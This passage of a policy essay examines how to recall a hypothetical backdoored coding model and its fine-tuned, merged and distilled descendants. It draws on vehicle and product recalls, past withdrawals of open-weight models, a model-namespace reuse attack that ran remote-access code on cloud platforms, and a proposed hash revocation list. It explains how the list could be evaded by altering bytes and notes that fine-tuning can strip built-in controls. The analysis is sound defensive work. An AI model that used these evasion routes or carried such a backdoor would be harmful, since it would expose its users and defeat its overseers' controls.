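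Misalignment may be easier to repair when it comes from narrow fine-tuning. Askin and colleagues restored misaligned student models to near their original level of alignment by training them with an aligned teacher, and the improvement held on the kinds of task that had made them misaligned. They suggest that the original models' extensive safety training may have helped. A model that was misaligned before its safety training would have no earlier aligned state to return to.

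### Three policies for derived models

The developer of coder-3 or a regulator could revoke all 300 derived models, presume them defective until someone retests them, or revoke only those that fail a test. Until the models are tested, the first two options restrict any that are sound, while the third leaves any defective ones in use.

Suppose 180 of the 300 have inherited the backdoor and 120 are sound. Replacing a model costs its developer $50,000, and testing one costs $5,000. The test catches 90% of faulty models and raises no false alarms. If testing is voluntary, developers test only 20% of the models.

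| Policy | Sound models revoked | Cost to developers of sound models | Faulty models left in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke all | 120 | $6 million | 0 |
| Presume defective until retested | 0 | $600,000 | 18 |
| Revoke only those that fail | 0 | $120,000 | 148 |

Revoking every derived model costs developers a total of $5.4 million more than retesting them and removes 18 more faulty models. The extra cost is worthwhile only if those 18 models would do an average of more than $300,000 of harm each. A model that writes software for hospitals might do that much harm, unlike one that names variables in hobby projects.

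Waiting for proof may hurt developers whose models are sound, because customers can't tell sound models from faulty ones until they are tested and may abandon both. Retesting lets these developers show that their models are sound, but the models have to stay offline in the meantime.

The best policy depends on how the developer made the model:

- **Adapters and quantised copies:** Revoke them along with coder-3, because they contain it or run on top of it. An innocent developer can train a new adapter on coder-2 fairly cheaply if they still have the training data.
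- **Full fine-tunes:** Presume them defective until retested. If one fails, its developer can repair it and test it again, or repeat the fine-tuning on coder-2. Someone who has lost the training data could lose the whole product.
- **Merges:** Presume them defective too, and test the merged model itself. If it fails, its developer can merge the other components again without coder-3.
- **Distilled models:** Presume them defective if they share coder-3's base model. Otherwise, revoke only those that fail, but search the training data for the trigger first. If the data contains it, the model needs a full test.

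For safety-critical uses, even a clean test may not be enough, and the developer should replace any model that was likely to inherit the fault.

Someone also has to pay for the tests. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that fine-tunes another company's model can take on some of a provider's duties. But the Commission's guidelines set a threshold of one-third of the original training compute, according to Afdideh and colleagues, and few fine-tunes use close to that much. Most small developers would therefore have neither a legal duty to test nor much money for it. The developer of coder-3 caused the problem and knows the trigger, so it should offer free tests and repairs. It could run the tests itself rather than publish the trigger, which would help attackers exploit every copy still in use.

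The developers of many derived models have abandoned them, and nobody will retest them. Under a presumption of defect, these models would stay flagged indefinitely, which seems right because nobody is there to repair them.

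## What product recalls achieve

A warning about models derived from coder-3 helps only if the people using them receive it and act on it. Recalls of cars, medicines and household goods show how often that happens. A recall has six parts: a duty to report the defect, an authority that can order action, a way to identify the affected products, a notice to the people who have them, a remedy, and a check on how many products received the remedy. US car recalls are unusually well documented, and about four in ten recalled vehicles remain unrepaired more than a year after a free repair becomes available.

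### Reporting a defect and ordering a recall

A carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, within five working days and may have to pay a penalty if it is late, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. NHTSA can also decide that a vehicle is defective even if its maker disagrees. No US regulator has a comparable general power over AI models.

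The duty to report works only if companies are honest. The Japanese supplier Takata, whose airbags led to the largest car recall in US history, pleaded guilty in 2017 to giving carmakers false test data. Its inflators, which fill the airbags, contained a propellant that can degrade after years of heat and humidity and make the inflator burst in a crash, spraying metal at the people in the car. If Takata had reported its real test results, carmakers could have started the recall with far fewer cars to repair. An AI developer could also keep quiet about a backdoor, which would be harder for outsiders to notice than an exploding airbag.

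US recalls are compulsory for the manufacturer, but GAO notes that federal law doesn't require private owners to get the repair. The law does prohibit selling a new car, or renting out any car, with an unrepaired recall. Some countries are stricter. Since 2018, Japan has refused to pass cars with certain unrepaired Takata airbags at their regular inspection. Australia made its Takata recall compulsory, and its states could refuse to register unrepaired cars. Carmakers there eventually repaired or otherwise accounted for over 99% of the affected vehicles.

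On December 1, 2026, Eric Green, who runs a compensation fund for Takata's victims, urged US states to require the recall repair before owners can renew a registration or sell the car. No state has adopted the proposal, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion*.

### Tracing the affected products

Cars are easy to identify. Each has a unique vehicle identification number, the maker knows which cars it built with a faulty part, and state registers link most cars to an owner. A car keeps its number when someone repaints it or replaces its engine, whereas a model's file hash changes after any fine-tuning.

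Medical devices sold in the US have a unique device identifier with two parts. One identifies the manufacturer and the version of the device, and the other gives details such as the lot or serial number. If only one lot of pacemakers is faulty, a hospital can use the second part to find the affected patients, provided it recorded each pacemaker's identifier when implanting it. A developer could similarly identify both the version of a model and each copy it supplies to a customer.

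A 2013 US law requires a serial number on most packages of prescription medicine. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies must also exchange electronic records of each package as it changes hands, a requirement phased in from 2025. The tracing stops at the pharmacy, which may not record which package a patient took home.

The tracing rules for food are the most relevant to derived models. A 2022 rule from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers riskier foods such as leafy greens and soft cheeses. Companies must give each batch a code and be able to send the FDA their tracing records within 24 hours. A company that mixes several batches into a bagged salad must give the salad a new code and record the codes of the batches in it. Most model makers don't keep this kind of record. The food industry found the rule difficult too, and the FDA has postponed compliance from January 2026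 to July 2028.

Without good tracing, a recall has to cover far more than the faulty products. In November 2018, US health officials told the whole country to throw away its romaine lettuce because they couldn't yet tell which farms had grown the contaminated heads. If a company logs only that "an AI model" wrote its code, it may likewise have to recheck all of that code.

### Products without a register of owners

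Most household goods have no register of owners. In 2017, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, but only about 6% of those that consumers had already bought. The overall figure was higher because it included unsold stock, which shops can take off their shelves. A developer recalling an AI model could inflate its success rate in the same way, by counting the hosted copies it had switched off together with the downloaded ones.

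The 6% figure probably makes the danger look worse than it is, since many people throw away a cheap product without telling anyone. But the response was about 50% when companies could contact buyers directly, so makers of cots and some other baby products in the US must include a registration card. The card helps only if the buyer fills it in, and the maker loses track again when a family gives the cot away.

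### How many recalled cars get repaired

NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) calculates the completion rate as

repaired vehicles / (recalled vehicles − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable).

To compare recalls fairly, NHTSA uses the repair rate in the fifth quarter after the repair became available. Vehicles that a mechanic inspected and found sound count as repaired. For the major carmakers, the rate was 61% across all vehicles recalled between 2010 and 2022, ranging from 52% for recalls issued in 2015 to 69% for those issued in 2022. The carmakers supply the numbers, and NHTSA can't verify them.

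A recall's completion rate can rise without any more repairs. If a carmaker recalls 100,000 cars and repairs 60,000, the rate is 60%. If it then learns that 20,000 of the unrepaired cars have been scrapped, the rate becomes 75%, because 60,000 of the remaining 80,000 are repaired. Excluding scrapped cars is reasonable, since they can't hurt anyone, but the rate then measures how many dangerous cars are left rather than how many owners responded.

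Owners of older cars are much less likely to get recall repairs done. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report* (2021) compares two recalls of the Toyota Camry in 2013. The completion rate was 88% for the 2013 model and 37% for the 2003 model. Old cars have often been resold, and their owners rarely visit the maker's dealers.

The 2025 report shows the same pattern, although one of its tables seems to contain a mistake. For recalls issued between 2018 and 2022, that table gives a rate of 84% when the oldest car was no more than three years old, 34% at four to nine years and 63% at ten or more. The last two labels are probably swapped, because the report's figures for individual model years generally fall with age.

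Completion rates also tend to fall when repairs are delayed. NHTSA found rates of roughly 80% when carmakers offered a repair within 60 days and 50% when owners had to wait a year. Some of the difference may have other causes, but the delay was one of the three best predictors of completion, along with the car's age and manufacturer. When no repair is ready, carmakers have to send owners a warning and then a second notice once one is. The developer of coder-3 should also send two notices, because customers need to know about the backdoor immediately but may forget about it before a clean replacement arrives.

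### The Takata airbags

Takata's airbag inflators have killed at least 28 people in the United States and injured more than 400, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). The recalls began in 2008 and grew to cover about 67 million inflators in the country.

Repairs of vehicles with defective Takata air bags were slow at first. Carmakers had repaired about 6% of the affected vehicles by November 2014 (Insurance Journal, 2014) and 36% of 31.5 million by September 2017, according to *Only a Third of U.S. Vehicles with Defective Takata Air Bags Repaired* (Insurance Journal, 2017). *Automakers boost Takata air bag recall completion rates* (Shepardson, 2018) gives figures that work out at 67% of 50 million inflators. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020) puts the rate at 79% for ten of the recall's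 twelve risk groups. These figures are only roughly comparable, because some count vehicles and others inflators, and the recall kept growing.

Buretta, the independent monitor who oversaw the recalls, found that campaigns for older cars tend to stall once about 60% of the cars are repaired if carmakers do little more than send occasional letters. By that point, the registration records for about half of the remaining cars are wrong. Each year, 20% to 30% of the ownership records for unrepaired older cars change. At 25% a year, only 42% of the records would still be correct after three years. An AI developer's customer contact list would also go out of date, so the developer should update it before an emergency.

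Owners were more likely to respond to a letter from someone other than the carmaker. When state motor-vehicle departments sent letters under their own logos, there were about three times as many repairs as Buretta would otherwise have expected. Even a letter from the water district in Compton, California, had a similar effect. The developer of coder-3 could ask cloud platforms and software suppliers to pass on its warning, since customers may pay more attention to a company they deal with every week.

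Convenience helped too. Half of the owners surveyed would travel no more than ten miles for the repair. Buretta's team ran two trials for one carmaker in which people went door to door to find unrepaired cars. The completion rate was 11 percentage points higher in the trial that offered repairs at the owner's home. A severe warning can also raise completion quickly. NHTSA reported that completion for 2006 Ford Rangers under a "do not drive" warning rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% in October.

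Carmakers used several measures at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed, and Buretta cautions against crediting any single one. Some of the improvements were also small in absolute terms. Postcards from local dealers got more than six times as many responses as standard postcards, but at most about 3% of recipients responded to the dealers' postcards.

More than 4.8 million vehicles on US roads still had unreplaced Takata inflators in 2026, according to data from the vehicle-history company CARFAX cited by Dealership Guy. Carmakers had to repeat some early repairs because they had installed new inflators with the same basic design. Customers who move from coder-3 to coder-2 could also need a second replacement if both versions have the backdoor.

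In November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled another 1.6 million vehicles with a type of Takata inflator that contains a drying agent. None of these inflators had burst, but tests and computer simulations had shown that they might, so the companies could act before anyone was hurt. This is a reason to look for faults in AI models that seem to work well. But Toyota doesn't expect to have replacement inflators until early 2027, and the delay may discourage some owners from getting the repair.

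### When removal is more dangerous than the fault

The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. In Class I, there is a reasonable chance that the product will cause serious harm or death. In Class II, the harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or serious harm is unlikely. In Class III, the product probably won't harm anyone.

A recall's class describes the danger but doesn't determine the remedy. In 2007, the device maker Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis leads, wires that connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart. The wires could break, and the defibrillator might then give painful shocks for no reason or fail to give a life-saving one. The recall was Class I, and about 268,000 people worldwide had the wires. But removing the wires could kill a patient, so doctors left most of them in place and monitored them. Medtronic also released software that could warn of a break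 earlier. The FDA uses the term "recall" both for removing a device and for correcting it where it is.

A hospital that has built a model into its emergency department's software could be in a similar position for a few days. If it has no tested fallback, switching the model off immediately might harm more patients than keeping it for a few narrow tasks, with a doctor checking every answer. But replacing software doesn't require surgery, so the hospital has much less reason to leave a faulty model in place permanently.

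The FDA also asks companies to check whether customers received a recall notice and followed it. The company contacts every business or person it needs to reach in the most thorough check, and only 2% of them in a less thorough one. A developer could likewise call every hospital that uses coder-3 and check only a sample of its other customers.

### Repairing cars over the air

Carmakers can now fix some faults by sending new software to the car over the internet. NHTSA officials told GAO that these recalls have very high completion rates because owners have to do very little. The table compares completion rates among Tesla's recalls after eight quarters. The figures come from NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* and, for Autopilot, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

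| Tesla recall | Type of repair | Vehicles | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, too few safeguards against misuse | Software | 2,031,220 | 98.8% |
| Full Self-Driving, unsafe at junctions | Software | 362,758 | 96.5% |
| Missing warning of low brake fluid | Software | 54,676 | 99.1% |
| Seat belt that may detach | Physical | 15,869 | 87.4% |
| Loose seat frame | Physical | 3,470 | 74.3% |

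Five recalls from one company don't prove much, but the difference is large and has an obvious explanation. The software repairs were also fast. Tesla had fixed 89.7% of the cars in the Autopilot recall by the first quarterly report.

Almost 24,000 cars in that recall still lacked the update after two years. Some may have been scrapped, stolen or exported. Tesla reported no such cars, which is hard to believe for a fleet of two million. Others may rarely connect to the internet.

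A recall can also have a high completion rate and still fail to fix the fault. In April 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether the Autopilot update was adequate, because some updated cars had crashed. A developer that sends every customer a repaired model would still need to test whether the fault was gone.

Over-the-air repair is the kind of product recall most like withdrawing a hosted model. Withdrawing a hosted model is easier, because the provider doesn't have to wait for customers' machines to install anything. A car repaired over the air is more like a model that runs on a customer's computer and updates itself automatically. A recall of such a model could have a completion rate close to 100%, as long as customers leave the updates on.

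### What an AI recall would need

AI developers and regulators already have some of the parts of a recall system:

| Part | What exists for AI | What is missing | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Incident-reporting laws in the EU and some US states | A clear duty to report a backdoor before it causes serious harm | Legislators |
| Authority | The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models | A general US power to order a recall | Congress |
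| Identification | Version names and file hashes | An identifier that carries over to derived models | Developers and download sites |
| Notice | Customer accounts for hosted models | Contact details for people with downloaded copies | Download sites and resellers |
| Remedy | Rollback, retraining and replacement | A tested substitute, ready in advance | The original developer |
| Completion check | Providers' logs of hosted use | Published completion rates that outsiders can verify | Regulators and auditors |

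The easiest improvement would probably be to notify users more reliably. A download site could let users register an email address for safety warnings about a particular model, and resellers could agree in their contracts to forward them. A new legal power would take longer to create, and it would achieve little if nobody knew whom to contact.

### Where the comparison fails

A car manufacturer knows how many cars it built, and owners can't copy them, so it can calculate a meaningful completion rate for a recall. Suppose the developer of coder-3 knows of 1,000 downloaded copies and gets 900 deleted. It can report a rate of 90%, but if 5,000 copies exist, the true rate is 18%. Someone who has deleted a copy can also download another from an unofficial site.

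Recalled products also rarely become part of other products, except in food. In 2009, salmonella at one US peanut processor led to recalls of more than 3,900 products from hundreds of companies, including biscuits, ice cream and pet food. Tracing these products resembles searching for derived models, but it was easier because the companies generally knew that they had bought peanuts. It also didn't involve successive generations, whereas a distilled model can pass an inherited fault to models trained on its answers.

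A mechanic can usually confirm that a car has the faulty part by checking a serial number, and can be sure the part is gone after replacing it. A model has no such part to inspect, and the experiments on repairing backdoored models showed that a fault can seem to disappear and later return. A completion rate for models should therefore count only copies that have been deleted, replaced with a clean version, or repaired and then tested for the fault.

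## Recalling weights that have been downloaded

The usual argument that downloaded weights can't be recalled has four premises:

1. Anyone can make a perfect copy at almost no cost.
2. Nobody knows who holds the copies.
3. Running a copy requires no permission.
4. Holders gain nothing by giving up their copy.

Toh and Jain add that a developer can limit, update or shut down a model it hosts, but not a copy that someone has downloaded. That is true, but hosting sites, cloud companies and whoever holds the copy can still act.

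### What happened when developers withdrew open models

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. The team apologised on April 16 for missing a required test for toxic output, according to Android Authority. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board is supposed to approve every model before publication, as Slashdot's *Microsoft takes down AI model published by Beijing-based researchers* explains. But several people had already downloaded WizardLM-2 and re-uploaded it to both sites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded a week later that nobody could ever remove it from the internet.

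OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, launched WizardLM-2 just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* shows that the company kept offering the model after the withdrawal and tested it for toxicity itself. OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a customer who had heard about the withdrawal might not have realised they were using the same model.

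In August 2024, the AI company Runway took down its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator from 2022. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned others to switch to another copy. Runway doesn't appear to have given a reason. Eight months earlier, the Stanford Internet Observatory had recommended withdrawing models trained on the LAION-5B dataset, but there is no evidence that this prompted Runway's decision. Volunteers had a replacement page up by September 7, and Hugging Face later showed 2.36 million downloads for it. The withdrawal mainly changed the address from which people downloaded the model.

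Later withdrawals went much the same way. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) records that the company released a speech generator on August 25, 2025, and removed its code 11 days later because people had misused it. Microsoft also took down the weights of a larger version. *vibevoice-models*, a page that offers copies, notes that the model's permissive MIT licence still covers them. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) reports that Microsoft released an image model under the same licence in July 2026. The original has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but a user has posted an unmodified copy there, also called *Mage-Flow*, so that researchers can still get it.

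In each of these cases, the developer withdrew the model but does not appear to have recalled it by asking people to delete their copies. None of the developers reported a fault that would hurt whoever was running the model. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how people would respond to a warning that their copy has a backdoor.

### Testing the four premises

Model weights can remain available after they are deleted from the site that first hosted them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that 63.0% of the sexual image models it examined on one archive site had been deleted from their original site at least once but were still available. However, exact copies are the easiest to recognise because they have the same file hash as the original.

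People have already used hashes to find re-uploaded models. In 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. Some users had used these models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Users uploaded over 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model" and built a website where anyone could enter a deleted model's hash to find the new copy. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how a reporter found the copies by looking up details from two researchers' list of deleted models. Hugging Face could have used the same list to find and remove them.

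The second premise is true of individual holders, but most copies seem to come from relatively few people. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) studied models that people had modified to remove their safety training. It found 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies, and one of them, which had uploaded 936, has since disappeared from the site along with its models. *Monet* (2026) found a similar concentration among archived image models intended for harmful services. It traced 3,820 files to Hugging Face, and 424 accounts had uploaded all of them.

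Hugging Face (2026) also reports that individuals and small groups who compress and redistribute models now influence much of what people run. The developer of coder-3, the hypothetical coding model with a backdoor, could ask these people to take down their copies and warn their users. It could also contact Ollama, a popular service for running models on one's own computer. In 10a Labs' study, 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama.

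A developer can learn more about who holds a model's weights by *gating* the model, which means requiring people to meet the developer's conditions before they download the weights. *Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry* (vaidyas, 2026) describes how Microsoft's cloud customers can now use gated models. If coder-3 had been gated, its developer could email everyone who had requested access, but not the people they had passed copies to.

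The third premise is true of someone with their own computer and a copy under the MIT licence. But many people rent computers from cloud companies, which can refuse to run a model. A developer could also write a licence that requires users to stop using a version after a safety notice. Law-abiding companies would probably comply, if only because continued use would expose them to lawsuits.

The fourth premise is false for most backdoors, since a company that runs coder-3 would want a clean replacement. But it is true of someone who downloaded a voice generator to impersonate people, because they want the model for the same reason its developer withdrew it.

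Some copies will survive any recall, but this doesn't make a recall pointless. Car recalls miss many vehicles too.

### When someone takes over an abandoned name

Withdrawing a model by deleting the account that published it can make users less safe. Many programs download a model from Hugging Face by its author and name, such as "AIOrg/Translator". *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that after an author deletes their account, anyone can register the account name and upload a different model under the old model name. Programs that request the original model will then download the new one instead.

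The same thing can happen after an author moves a model to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working without being updated. If the author then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and those programs get the attacker's model.

Saraf and Balassiano found that Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered one of these account names for each platform and uploaded models containing code that would give them remote access to the machine running it. Both platforms ran the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that requested models under names anyone could claim.

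The developer of coder-3 should therefore keep its account and its model page. It can remove the weights and replace them with a warning and a link to a clean version.

Users can protect themselves by specifying the exact version to download or keeping a copy they have already checked. But a private copy keeps working after the developer withdraws the model, so its owner needs some other way to learn about the fault.

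### How a revocation list would work

A public list of revoked models could provide that warning. It would work as follows:

1. When the developer releases a model, it computes a hash of every file and signs the list of hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a tool that does this.
2. To revoke the model, the developer signs a notice containing the hashes, the reason, the effective date and a suggested replacement. It sends this notice to a public register.
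3. The software that loads models regularly downloads the full list of revoked hashes and compares each model with it before loading.
4. If the model is on the list, the software refuses to load it. If the software can't get a recent list, it either refuses or continues with a warning, depending on how dangerous a mistake would be.

Requiring the developer's signature on the notice prevents a competitor from falsely revoking the model. If the developer has shut down or denies the fault, the register could accept a notice without it once two independent security organisations have reproduced the problem.

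Parts of this system already exist. By April 2025, a security database linked to Hugging Face held scan results for 1.4 million model repositories. But Nguyen and colleagues found that 185 software packages and over 1,200 applications on Hugging Face still used models flagged in this database. One flagged sentiment classifier appeared in 449 code repositories, five of which distributed ready-to-run software containing the model. The researchers also found that developers often relied on permissive default settings or turned safeguards off. Popular loading software would therefore have to check the list by default.

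The list would be small enough for every computer. Hugging Face has more than two million models. Even if the register revoked all of them and stored one 32-byte hash for each, the list would take up

2,000,000 × 32 bytes = 64 MB

before compression. A single model with 14 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is more than 400 times as large. A list of just the 16,977 models in Nguyen and colleagues' study would take about 0.5 MB. Computing the hash of a 28 GB model takes about half a minute at 1 GB per second, which is tolerable before a model's first use.

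### Copies the list would miss

The main weakness of the list is that changing a single byte of a file gives it a new hash. This can easily happen without any intention to evade a check. For example, according to PromptLayer's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, an archive of Stable Diffusion 1.5 contains one file with the same hash as the original and another that stores the weights less precisely and has extra information at the start. A list containing only the original's hash would miss the second file.

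10a Labs' figures give a rough idea of how many copies the register would cover. If it listed only the 3,471 original models, it would cover 30% of the 11,635 originals and compressed copies. Adding the copies made by the three busiest accounts would raise this to 66%. If 90% of holders used software that checks the register, and holders were spread evenly across the copies, the register would stop about 59% of them from using the model, which is close to the completion rate for US car recalls. The developer could raise that share by using the provenance tests described earlier to find altered copies on hosting sites, then adding their hashes to the register.

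None of this would stop someone trying to evade the list. They could quickly change one byte of the file, or write a program that gives every downloader a slightly different file.

An organisation with high security needs could use an *allowlist* instead, so that its computers load only approved models. They would reject a file with even one changed byte, because its new hash would not be on the list. This could work well for a hospital that uses five models, but would be impractical for a researcher who makes several new models a day.

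### Blocking by hosting sites and clouds

Hosting sites and cloud companies could also check the revocation list, which would protect customers whose own software doesn't check it. After Saraf and Balassiano reported their attack in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared, and it now prevents customers from deploying them through its model catalogue. Google could block revoked models the same way. A customer could still copy the weights onto an ordinary rented server, but few people who had read the warning would want to.

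Hugging Face could compare the hash of every upload with the list. This would be more reliable than its current approach, which depends heavily on user reports. *Monet* found that most repositories containing archived models had no meaningful description, so users would have had trouble recognising what to report.

Hosting sites also need clear rules about what to remove. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for cyberattacks. It left up another version by the same creator and similar models by other people, without explaining why. Deciding what to remove is difficult in such cases because security researchers also want models that don't refuse their requests. A rule against confirmed backdoors would be easier to write and apply,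 since hardly anyone outside research has a legitimate reason to use a backdoored model.

If the big sites blocked coder-3, some copies would move to archives that preserve deleted models. Blocking is still worth doing, because most people who want a coding model will not look for coder-3 on an obscure archive.

### Hardware checks

*Attestation* lets a computer prove to someone else which model it is running. A secure part of the hardware records the hash of the model as it loads and signs the record with a key that the computer's owner can't extract. A hospital could demand this record from a software supplier and refuse to send patient data unless the model was on its allowlist. The supplier would then have trouble secretly running coder-3. But attestation can't stop someone from running the model at home if they don't need to prove anything to anyone.

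In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. For 15 of them, a major provider already used the underlying technology commercially. But none was adequate against a technically advanced state that runs the model itself, and the ratings don't cover people who run models on their own computers. Ansari also warned that fine-tuning can remove any control built into the model, though controls on the platform that runs it may survive.

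The renewable licences discussed under expiry could let a developer recall copies, but only if it encrypted the weights before release.

A government could try to close this gap by requiring all new AI chips to refuse unapproved models. The chips would need an allowlist, because a revocation list is easy to evade, and every researcher who changed a model would need permission to run the result. Determined attackers could still use older chips. The rule would burden millions of legitimate users, and whoever controlled the allowlist would decide which models anyone could run. These harms seem far too great to accept for the sake of recalling an occasional backdoored coding model.

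### The argument over central control

Toh and Jain propose that people should be able to download small educational models freely, but should use frontier models only through services that check their identity and can cut them off. The strongest reason for restricting access is that some harm can't be undone. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a recall that reached 59% of copies would be almost useless, so the developer has to decide before anyone downloads the model whether it is safe to release. That decision is becoming more important. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the most capable open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

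Open weights have benefits that central control could destroy. People can use them without sending private data to a company, adapt them to languages that big developers neglect, and audit them independently. Open weights also make users less dependent on a few providers.

Hugging Face used an open model to analyse an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Its staff first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). They then ran the open model GLM 5.2 on their own machines, which Hugging Face noted also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. If an authority had already disabled every copy of GLM 5.2 because it could assist hackers, Hugging Face would have lost a useful tool.

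This is a good argument against broad powers to disable models, but not against a list of confirmed backdoors, which would not have included GLM 5.2. However, a narrow list might not stay narrow. A government could press for the listing of models that produce criticism of it, or a company could try to get a rival's model listed. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes this concern more pressing, because Nvidia has a commercial interest in which models people use and now owns the largest hosting site. The register should therefore include the reason for every entry and the name of whoever requested it, and developers should be able to appeal.

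Privacy is another reason to prefer a list that each computer checks for itself, as Firefox does with CRLite. Ansari points out that monitoring every use of a model intrudes on users much more than monitoring how developers train it. Cloud companies can check a model's hash when a customer loads it, without reading prompts.

Researchers also need access to revoked models, for example to look for a second trigger or test a repair. Hugging Face could move coder-3's weights to a restricted page for verified researchers instead of deleting them. Loading software could let users override a block after a clear warning. This would make the block easier to bypass, but anyone determined to bypass it could remove the check anyway.

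### Who would be protected

How much a revocation list helps depends on who suffers from the model's fault:

| Fault | Who is harmed | Would holders want to stop using the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Holders and their customers | Yes, almost always |
| Misaligned aim | Holders and other people | Usually, unless the model is very useful to them |
| Willingness to help with crime | Other people | Not if they want it for that purpose |

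Hostile users can ignore the list in all three cases, but this matters much less for a backdoor. Whoever planted the backdoor in coder-3 benefits only when other people run the model, so each company that follows the list is one fewer target.

A criminal with one copy of a model that helps write ransomware can attack thousands of victims. Even if 99% of holders deleted the model, those who kept it would probably include the people most likely to misuse it.
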